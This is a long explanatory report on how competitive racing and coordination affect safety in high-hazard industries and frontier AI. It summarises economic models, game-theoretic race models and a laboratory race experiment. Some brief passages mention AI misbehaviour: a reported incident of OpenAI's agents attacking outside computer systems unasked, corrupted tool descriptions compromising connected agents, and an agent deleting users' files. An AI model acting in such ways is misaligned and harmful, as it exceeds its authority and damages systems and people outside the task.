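# Coordination, competitive speed and safety in high-hazard technologies

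## What is being compared, and how safety adds up across actors

High-hazard technologies are those whose rare failures can kill many people or do damage far beyond the operator. Familiar examples are nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants, offshore oil rigs, spacecraft and vaccines, and some people who build the most capable AI systems now describe their products in similar terms. In each field, several companies or states work on the same technology at once. They compete, and an actor that fears arriving second may hurry or spend less on safety, which this report calls "racing". They also coordinate by accepting arrangements that make each actor's safety conduct depend on shared rules, information or sanctions.

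The institutions hypothesis holds that an industry is safe mainly because of coordination through common rules, peer inspection, pooled accident data and outside enforcement. If so, accident rates should fall after such institutions are set up, fall further where the institutions have more power to enforce their rules, and stay low when a new company takes the lead. An industry that kept having disasters despite strong institutions would count against the hypothesis, as would an industry that became safe with hardly any institutions.

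The leader hypothesis holds that an industry's safety depends mostly on its fastest actor. The front-runner influences how much testing seems normal, what customers and regulators expect, and how fast rivals must move to keep up. If this influence is decisive, the industry's safety should change when the front-runner changes its habits or is replaced, even if the rules stay the same. If the front-runner were careful and its rivals still kept having accidents, that would count against the hypothesis.

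The two hypotheses are hard to separate in practice. Institutions tend to appear after a disaster, when every firm would have been more careful for a while anyway. Equipment also improves over time. And a front-runner may write the first draft of the common rules, in which case both hypotheses could explain the same improvement. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found broad agreement among papers on racing that competition undermines precautions. The papers differ mainly on whether anyone can make cooperation between developers and states credible and enforceable.

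The main frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta and Amazon also train their own models, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens more developers in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. The leading company changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for roughly a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead lasted only a little over three months. So over a decade of AI, "the conduct of the leader" may be the conduct of several companies in turn. If they all behave alike, a shared institution or a shared pressure would be an obvious possible explanation.

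### Kinds of speed and kinds of coordination

Speed of development is how quickly an actor makes its technology more capable. Speed of deployment is how quickly it puts that technology into use. Speed of safety response is how quickly the actor, its regulators and the people exposed to the hazard find and deal with faults. These speeds can differ. For example, a company that trains a powerful model early but releases it late develops quickly and deploys slowly. The late release protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from theft of the model or an accident during testing.

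Current arguments for slowing AI down are mostly about the gap between the speed of development and the speed of the response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for developers to advance capabilities slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and says explicitly that this does not mean halting training. He also argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time offered too little to study. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, gives concrete examples of the gap: passing a bill can take longer than a model generation, and network defenders may still be recovering from one strong hacking model when a freely downloadable equivalent comes out. A quicker response would also narrow these gaps, so a fast developer whose industry catches faults within days may well be safer than a slow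 one whose industry never looks for them.

Coordination should also be divided by what actors agree on: standards, such as the tests a model must pass; information, such as who reports accidents and who may inspect; or pace, meaning how fast anyone may go. An agreement on one does not imply an agreement on the others. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports a voluntary agreement under which several AI companies would set up internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee evaluate the results. These steps concern standards and information, and none of them limits pace.

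Leicht, writing from the other side, insists on the same separation. Someone may oppose every substantive safety rule and still want the frontier to move more slowly, or want strict rules and no speed limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing narrowly, as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction reach AIs above a specified level of capability. Pace is probably the hardest of the three to agree on, because it directly affects the lead, the time or capability by which the front-runner is ahead. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 frontier-company employees, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the tools for a joint slowdown do not yet exist. Amodei adds that some forms of joint slowdown are legally difficult without government support.

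### Three ways for safety to add up

How much a leader or an institution can achieve depends on how the efforts of separate actors combine to produce everyone's safety. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked through the main cases in 1983, and Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer systems. Varian illustrates the cases with city walls. If the city's defence depends on the wall's total strength, to which every builder adds, safety is summed. If it depends on the wall's lowest point, safety is weakest-link, and the least careful builder sets the level for everyone. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety is best-shot, and one good builder is enough.

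In Varian's model, actor *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ* that costs *cᵢ* per unit, and gains *vᵢ* if the system does not fail. The probability *P* that it does not fail rises with *F*, which is *x₁ + x₂* in the summed case, min(*x₁*, *x₂*) in the weakest-link case and max(*x₁*, *x₂*) in the best-shot case. Each actor picks the effort that maximises *vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ*, and Varian compares these choices with the efforts that would be best for the actors jointly.

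With summed effort, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the others free ride on the safety it provides. Total effort is too low because the one contributor considers only its own benefit. Varian finds the same outcome in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the whole system.

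If every actor values safety equally but faces different costs of care, adding actors makes a summed system more reliable, because the lowest cost among its providers of care tends to fall, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because its most reluctant member tends to be more reluctant. If AI hazards are of the weakest-link kind, Gul's contrast between three American leaders and a Chinese field of dozens describes a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

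Weakest-link hazards do not always call for institutions. Varian shows that when the actors are identical, the effort they choose separately in the weakest-link case is already the joint optimum, because an actor that shirks lowers its own safety along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed experimentally that free riding is lowest under weakest-link conditions and highest under best-shot ones. Separate choices can fall short of the joint optimum when actors differ in what care costs them or in how much they stand to lose. When actors have the same amount to lose, the joint optimum depends on the *average* cost of care, while separate choices depend on the *highest* cost. The gap between the two costs roughly indicates how much a common rule could improve on separate choices.

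Even identical actors can settle on too little effort, because any level up to some maximum is stable once everyone has adopted it. If one actor moves first and the others can see what it does, the only equilibrium in Varian's model is the highest stable level. That level is still no higher than the least willing actor would choose for itself, so moving first can keep actors from settling on a lower level but doesn't give the least willing actor a reason to do more. When efforts are summed, an early mover can hold back and leave the work to a rival, so total reliability ends up the same or lower.

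One legal remedy is a negligence rule, under which a court fixes a level of due care and only a party that falls below it pays for damage. This produces the right effort in a weakest-link system, whereas making parties pay for any damage, however careful they were, does not in general. The negligence rule helps partly by giving everyone a fixed level to converge on. It is debatable how much of this carries over to AI, though *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can be structurally similar to those in information security, which is close to the case Varian had in mind. It also matters whom a rule binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the makers of general-purpose AI together with the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, a weak standard that binds only the specialists can backfire,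 while suitable standards on both groups act as a commitment device and raise safety and performance above the levels in an unregulated market.

### Three actors, worked through

Suppose three actors run the same dangerous technology, and their probabilities of avoiding disaster over some period are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all three avoid disaster is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.784.

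| Change | Chance that all three avoid disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 0.784 |
| One leader goes from 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.791 |
| The laggard goes from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.882 |
| A leader's method removes nine-tenths of the risk, and all three adopt it | 0.978 |
| The same method, but the laggard does not adopt it | 0.798 |

Cutting the leader's risk tenfold hardly changes the total, but just halving the laggard's risk lowers the chance of at least one disaster from about 22 percent to 12 percent. Every actor's care affects the total, so this is not a pure weakest-link case, but it has a similar ceiling. While the laggard stays at 0.80, the total cannot exceed 0.80, even if both leaders are perfectly safe.

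The answer reverses when others can copy what the leader has found. Suppose the leader moved from 0.99 to 0.999 by finding a method that removes nine-tenths of any actor's risk. If all three adopt it, their probabilities become 0.999, 0.999 and 0.98, and the total is 0.978, much better than when the laggard halved its own risk. In this example, a single discovery by the most capable actor does more than a good deal of enforcement. But the last row of the table shows how much the gain depends on adoption. Although discovery is best-shot, each actor still has to use the method, and if the laggard finds it too slow or too expensive, nearly all of the gain disappears. Whether laggards adopt good methods unprompted is therefore one of the main questions for deciding between the two hypotheses.

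The example also treats all disasters as equally damaging. Suppose a front-runner's accident would do 100 units of damage and a laggard's only 1, because the front-runner's technology is more powerful. The front-runner's 1 percent risk then means an expected damage of 1 unit, against 0.2 for the laggard's 20 percent, so the front-runner's conduct matters most. Amodei's fear about swarms of AI agents follows similar reasoning, since the same degree of misalignment (systems pursuing ends their makers did not intend) does little harm at one level of capability and could be catastrophic at a higher one. The example also takes each actor's care as given, which formal models of racing do not.

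### When one actor's care depends on another's

Carelessness can spread between firms even when none of them is racing. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that depends partly on what other firms do. Their first example was an airline, which may receive a bomb in a bag that another carrier failed to screen.

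In an invented example, two airlines exchange bags, and a disaster costs the victim 100. An unprotected airline runs a 10 percent risk from its own failings, and an unprotected partner adds a 20 percent risk of passing on a disaster. Protection costs 9 and removes only the airline's own risk. If the partner is protected, protection saves the airline 10 in expected losses, so it is worth buying. If the partner is unprotected, protection saves only 8, because in a fifth of cases the airline would have lost the aircraft anyway, so it is not worth buying. Either both airlines protect themselves and pay 9 each, or neither does and each faces an expected loss of 28. In both situations, neither airline gains by changing its choice alone.

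Kunreuther and Heal found this all-or-nothing pattern among identical firms across a wide range of costs and risks. They also found that the incentive to protect can approach zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. In the example, ten unprotected partners cut the value of protection from 10 to about 1. The result assumes that a firm can suffer the loss only once. If a firm could suffer a second loss on top of the first, it would keep its full incentive to protect itself.

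In this model, firms that commit to protection first can lead others to follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, looked for the smallest group of firms whose protection would tip all the others into protecting themselves, and showed that it is also the cheapest such group. With two airlines, one that protects itself regardless of what the other does is enough, because the other then saves 10 by spending 9. With three airlines and the same costs, two must commit before the third follows, because if only one commits, each of the other two still faces an unprotected partner. The effect of one firm's commitment therefore depends on how many others are still unprotected. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that most of this literature has firms choosing in isolation, whereas in practice they can and do arrange their protection together,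 so they need not wait for tipping.

### Shared fate, free riding and the sorting of hazards

One reason for firms to do so is shared fate, a situation in which one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treat it as a commons in which the shared resource is intangible. They found that in the US chemical industry, one firm's accidents did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, and less after the industry formed a body to regulate itself. US nuclear operators are another case, and Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, examines the institute they formed to police one another. Firms in an industry do not always share a fate, however. BP's reputation fell by about half after its Deepwater Horizon rig blew out in 2010, but other oil companies suffered no detectable damage to theirs. Amodei asks AI companies to act as if their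 fate were shared. He says every frontier developer should behave as if the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, unasked, had happened to it.

Shared fate gives each firm a stake in the others' conduct, but a firm can still benefit from its industry's good reputation while leaving competitors to pay for maintaining it. The temptation to do this grows with the number of firms, because one more shirker is harder to notice in a larger industry.

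A reactor accident that discredits the whole industry is close to a pure weakest-link hazard. NEI Magazine reported that William Cavanaugh, the chair of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, told executives that a serious accident at any kind of plant, anywhere, could set back the industry's revival by 15 or 20 years. Even the best-run plant can't protect the industry from an accident elsewhere. Pooled accident reports are closer to the summed case, since each report adds to what everyone knows. A published safety technique is a best-shot case until someone finds it, and Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments suggest that free riding will be worst in this case, because each developer would prefer that a rival did the research.

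Networks of AI agents create a new form of the weakest-link problem. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a single server that hands out corrupted tool descriptions can compromise every agent that connects to it. The paper infers that compliance by the major companies will not be enough, which undermines the usual regulatory practice of concentrating enforcement on a few large firms.

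The problem of a dangerous model leaking changes type over time. While only one developer has such a model, that developer's security determines whether it leaks, and the leader hypothesis is correct. Once five developers have comparable models, a thief needs to breach only the least secure of the five. After a leak, safety depends on thousands of hospitals, banks and software maintainers repairing their systems, and the speed of their response matters more than anything the leader does.

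## How racing lowers safety in theory and in experiments

Varian's actors and Kunreuther and Heal's airlines neglect safety because care takes money or effort, or because other people's neglect makes it pointless, but they aren't trying to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a race. Its model is short enough to work through by hand, and later models relax its assumptions in different ways.

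### A race in which only the winner's care counts

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

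In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower's expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower must set its own safety slightly below *s − D*, which gives it an expected value of about *s − D*. The follower gains by overtaking only if *s − D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s > D/e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as *D/e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake.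 If *D/e* is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader is completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for races with more than two teams, where *D* is the gap between the top two teams.

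In this model, the leader's conduct determines the outcome, as in the leader hypothesis, but the leader has little freedom to choose how it acts. It would prefer to be safer and takes risks only because the follower would otherwise win with even fewer precautions. A larger lead or a friendlier rival would reduce this pressure, and the model is one source of the argument that a lead gives the leader time for safety.

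To calculate the overall risk across races, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Skill matters much more than corner-cutting when *μ* is large, but as *μ* gets close to zero, corner-cutting becomes nearly the only way to win and the teams take no precautions. If capabilities are public and *μ* is less than *e*, the probability of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). This is because the average gap between the top two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader when there are more teams.

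The probability of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table shows this probability, in percent, for a race with *μ* = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Only its own capability | 33 | 67 | 19 | 44 |
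| Everyone's capability | 42 | 67 | 23 | 45 |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, because a team has a reason to gamble if it learns that it is weak or that a rival is just behind it. Either of the other two conditions can be the safer one, depending on the parameters. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent under public knowledge and 78 percent under private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and about 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

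### Why each developer counts only part of the danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, fixes the safety effort and lets AI developers choose how fast to go, whereas Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose how careful to be. Each of Gan's three developers has its own computing capacity. At full speed, each uses half of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer picks one research share for the whole period.

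Using a model of a given capability adds some risk every month, and training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds some risk for each step up in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. A month of delay therefore adds risk because people live with the existing models for longer, but it also reduces risk because developers know more when they reach each later level. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard "the value of a month". In his calibration, this value would be negative without safety learning, and developers would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

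A developer that finishes a month earlier gains 0.25 percent from receiving its earnings sooner and another 2.5 percent from better odds of winning a commercial prize. It weighs this 2.75 percent gain against the danger that its own speed adds. A catastrophe at any of the three developers would wipe out all three, but the developer considers only its own loss, a third of the total. It will therefore accept a month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

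A common rule applies the same delay to all three developers. One of them wins the prize whatever the speed, so arriving a month earlier is worth only the 0.25 percent monthly discount, and the losses of all three count in the decision. Another month of delay is therefore worthwhile if its value exceeds 0.25 percent, a thirty-third of the threshold under racing. With *N* developers, those who are racing stop delaying when the value of another month equals *Nr + κ(N − 1)π*, while those under a common rule stop when it equals *r*. The monthly discount rate is *r*, the prize's share of the industry's final value is *π*, and *κ* measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning.

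| Case in Gan's baseline | Share of computing capacity for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They still race for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one research share | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
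| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest and the shared hazard strengthen each other. Removing either one slows the developers a great deal, and they race at 50 percent only when both are present. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, 39 percent if it is removed second, and 65 percent on average.

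A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, and the fall in risk from 75 percent to 5.8 percent depends on holding it for years. If governments or companies would tolerate only one extra year, the best common rule still leaves a 47 percent risk, which is a large improvement on 75 percent but far above 5.8 percent.

One developer acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the rule would set, its two rivals slow from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. In the baseline, they don't respond to small acts of restraint, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

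Requiring extra safety effort has a similar problem. If every developer had to put 25 percent of its capacity into safety, racing developers would raise their research share to the remaining 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. If they also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

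Gan's most surprising result is that open publication could slow developers to the coordinated pace without any rule on speed. If every developer published each capability finding immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also change everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each would strike the balance between them that a common rule would set. Gan points out that real releases come late, which restores a head start, and that companies keep some research private. The findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out. The result explains well what drives the race, but it is a poor forecast of what would happen if one company released its model.

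### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes his baseline as an illustrative scenario. Its 18 months, 75 percent and three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, the proposal by Lifland and colleagues, who chose the figures by judgment. Gan also assumes that racing developers devote half their capacity to research, and chooses *κ* so that the model reproduces that share. The model therefore explains what could make companies race for 18 months, but it doesn't predict that they will.

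This calibration assumes fairly mild competition, with a year's head start multiplying a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, a three-month lead, about as long as any that Epoch AI has recorded since GPT-4's, multiplies them by about 1.25. If *κ* were half as large, racing developers would put only 8 percent of their capacity into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If AI customers switch easily to whichever model is best that quarter, that is a reason to prefer a lower *κ*.

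In some cases, no value of *κ* makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. The fit fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because each month is then so dangerous that getting through quickly avoids a lot of exposure. If *κ* keeps its baseline value, developers facing a 12-month takeoff choose the 95 percent maximum. The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the shared hazard are then enough to push developers past 50 percent even without a contest.

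The low-risk case matters because surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of only 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they are not directly comparable, and Gan uses 25 percent as a cautious lower case. In that case, the common rule still reduces the risk a lot, from 25 percent to 3.8 percent. But the contest accounts for only 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule on average, and shared hazard becomes the larger cause, so the advantage of a common rule is more robust than any particular explanation of it.

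### When danger can stop a race

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms react to each other by changing speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and racing is no longer inevitable. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as that firm moves further past the threshold.

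Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both race instead of keeping to the safety threshold, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g*, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α − β*). A firm that slows while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the true, changing risk does.

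When the effective hazard is below the first amount, the firms race and cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the second, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not. For example, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1 when *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

The middle range resembles the all-or-nothing pattern in Kunreuther and Heal's airline case. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down if the other is determined to race. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If the rival races throughout, the leader's payoff per unit of its initial profit is 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. This tiny difference is enough to keep the race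 going, though a credible assurance that the rival would slow down too would end it.

When the hazard is high, a firm that is ahead benefits from slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the leader's capability determines the danger to both. A follower can't reduce the risk by stopping, because the leader can keep advancing.

If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that supports pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave the leader exposed in the meantime. Pacing is therefore easier to begin while the gap is small, and easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and firms are more patient. The model has only two firms, and safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do, so neither can neglect it. But the firms care only about lost profits, and they would be more willing to pace if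 they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, each firm deploys its capabilities after a fixed lag, and they stay hidden until then. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can therefore build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough, while above the upper boundary they can sustain it with any lag. Joint racing is again possible at every level of hazard, though under a weaker definition of equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

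Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information. In their model, teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only be a reason to cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so being observed makes cheating less attractive. This model seems to describe AI developers better as long as they can change course within weeks of seeing what a rival has done. Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit better near the end of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

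*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a catastrophe does not deter players from deploying early. In its model, the catastrophe harms every player alike, so it appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when they decide how early to deploy. The two models differ in whether holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. A player gains little safety by waiting if a rival will soon deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader does gain some safety by waiting, because the danger depends on how far the frontier has moved and the rival needs time to catch up.

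### How many competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

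There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though the expected value of AGI to them is negative. With fewer firms, each can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms race despite the negative expected value because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had stayed in the race, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about the technology and build it anyway, even if their warnings are sincere. It would also give them a selfish reason to want regulation, since an industry-wide rule lets each of them slow down without losing ground.

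The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at that number. In a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe.

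Gan also finds that more competitors make a race worse, but in his model each new developer brings its own capacity instead of taking a share of a fixed total. With two developers, each puts 11 percent of its capacity into research, and the risk is 53 percent. With three, each puts in 50 percent. With four or five, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent, and the risk is 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each developer adds its own fixed amount of hazard, individual developers may slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

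Under different assumptions, Polborn (2025) found the opposite in earlier work on dangerous competition. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All the players settle on the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines whether a level is an equilibrium, much as in Varian's weakest-link case. Theory alone is therefore not enough to recommend merging developers. The case for a merger is strongest if it would reduce the number of separate frontiers and the pressure on each, and weakest if it would leave two determined rivals.

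The models also differ over what one careful firm can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which sometimes benefits all of them. They see similar promise in a government AI project that puts safety before speed. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the restraint is large or the prize is big enough. At best, a careful leader can start a general slowdown, and at worst it loses its lead and brings only a fraction of the safety that a common rule would. Credibility matters in both cases, because rivals have no reason to respond to restraint they expect to end soon.

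### What people did in an experimental race

People may not behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. They played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technological race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved the player forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved the player forward one and a half steps.

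If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

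Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

A nine-round game shows how strong the temptation to choose Unsafe was. If both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 units when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent, and 7 when it is 90 percent, so mutual caution is clearly better in the two riskier groups. But even in the riskiest group, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect about 99 units, because that choice wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

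Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. They also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. In the 10 percent group, which they added later, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, so the level of risk had some effect.

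The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. In a regression that controlled for a player's position and earlier choices, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players whose first move was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's opening move. Among players whose own last move had been Unsafe, the estimate linked being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play. The evidence suggests that falling behind tempted players who had been playing safely, not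 that it increased unsafe play in general.

Even the imitation result needs some caution. In the type of statistical model the researchers had specified in advance, the effect of the opponent's last move was smaller and fell just short of significance. Each choice also depends on everything that has happened in the game, so these associations may not be causal.

The design also limits what the experiment can show about racing. Every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the catastrophe in Gan's model destroys every developer's stake, so the experiment bears on competition for a prize but not on a shared hazard. Participants also played for only a few pounds over twenty minutes, with no regulator or reputation to worry about. The results do lend some support to the idea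 that people copy a rival's risk-taking. If they do, an early act of restraint, or an early breach of it, would matter beyond its direct effect on safety.

### When customers punish unsafe products

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety only slows a team down. Real companies can also attract customers by being safe, because customers avoid products that fail. To allow for this, suppose that a team regains, through customers' approval, a fraction *k* of the score it loses with each precaution. The follower then has to drop more precautions to make up the same distance, and the leader's safety rises from *D/e* to *D*/(*e*(1 − *k*)).

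With a lead of 0.3, full enmity and *k* = 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 40 percent. Halving enmity would have the same effect. At *k* = 0.7 or more, the leader takes every precaution. If *k* were above 1, precautions would help a team win, and rivalry would make the whole industry safer.

The value of *k* will differ between hazards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, argues that "for many accident types, fierce competition should induce considerable safety investment", partly because safety is hard to separate from the quality of the product. For example, an AI agent that deletes its users' files is both unsafe and a bad product, and its maker will probably hear about the problem within days. Competition can even lead developers to spend too much on safety research, if it has high returns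 compared with other research.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes an exception for catastrophic risks, and argues that frontier developers neglect the research needed to investigate and reduce them. Its evidence is a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are suggestive, but they don't show how much testing the companies would have done without rivals. The economic reasoning is stronger. Customers can't reward a company for avoiding a disaster that has never happened, and they can't easily tell a careful company from a lucky one. For such risks, *k* is close to zero and the original formula applies. If this is right, competition should do less harm in industries where accidents are common enough for customers to compare companies' records than in industries where serious accidents are very rare.

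## Haste and competition in the accident record

Models and laboratory games can show how a race might make people less careful. Accident inquiries are a better guide to whether it has done so, because investigators can question the decision-makers and read what they wrote before the accident. Many inquiries describe production pressure, in which schedules, costs or rivals push an organisation towards its safety limits. Teams in the models know how much safety they are giving up, but in most of the cases below nobody made such a choice, and many of the people involved thought they were being careful enough.

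### How organisations drift towards accidents

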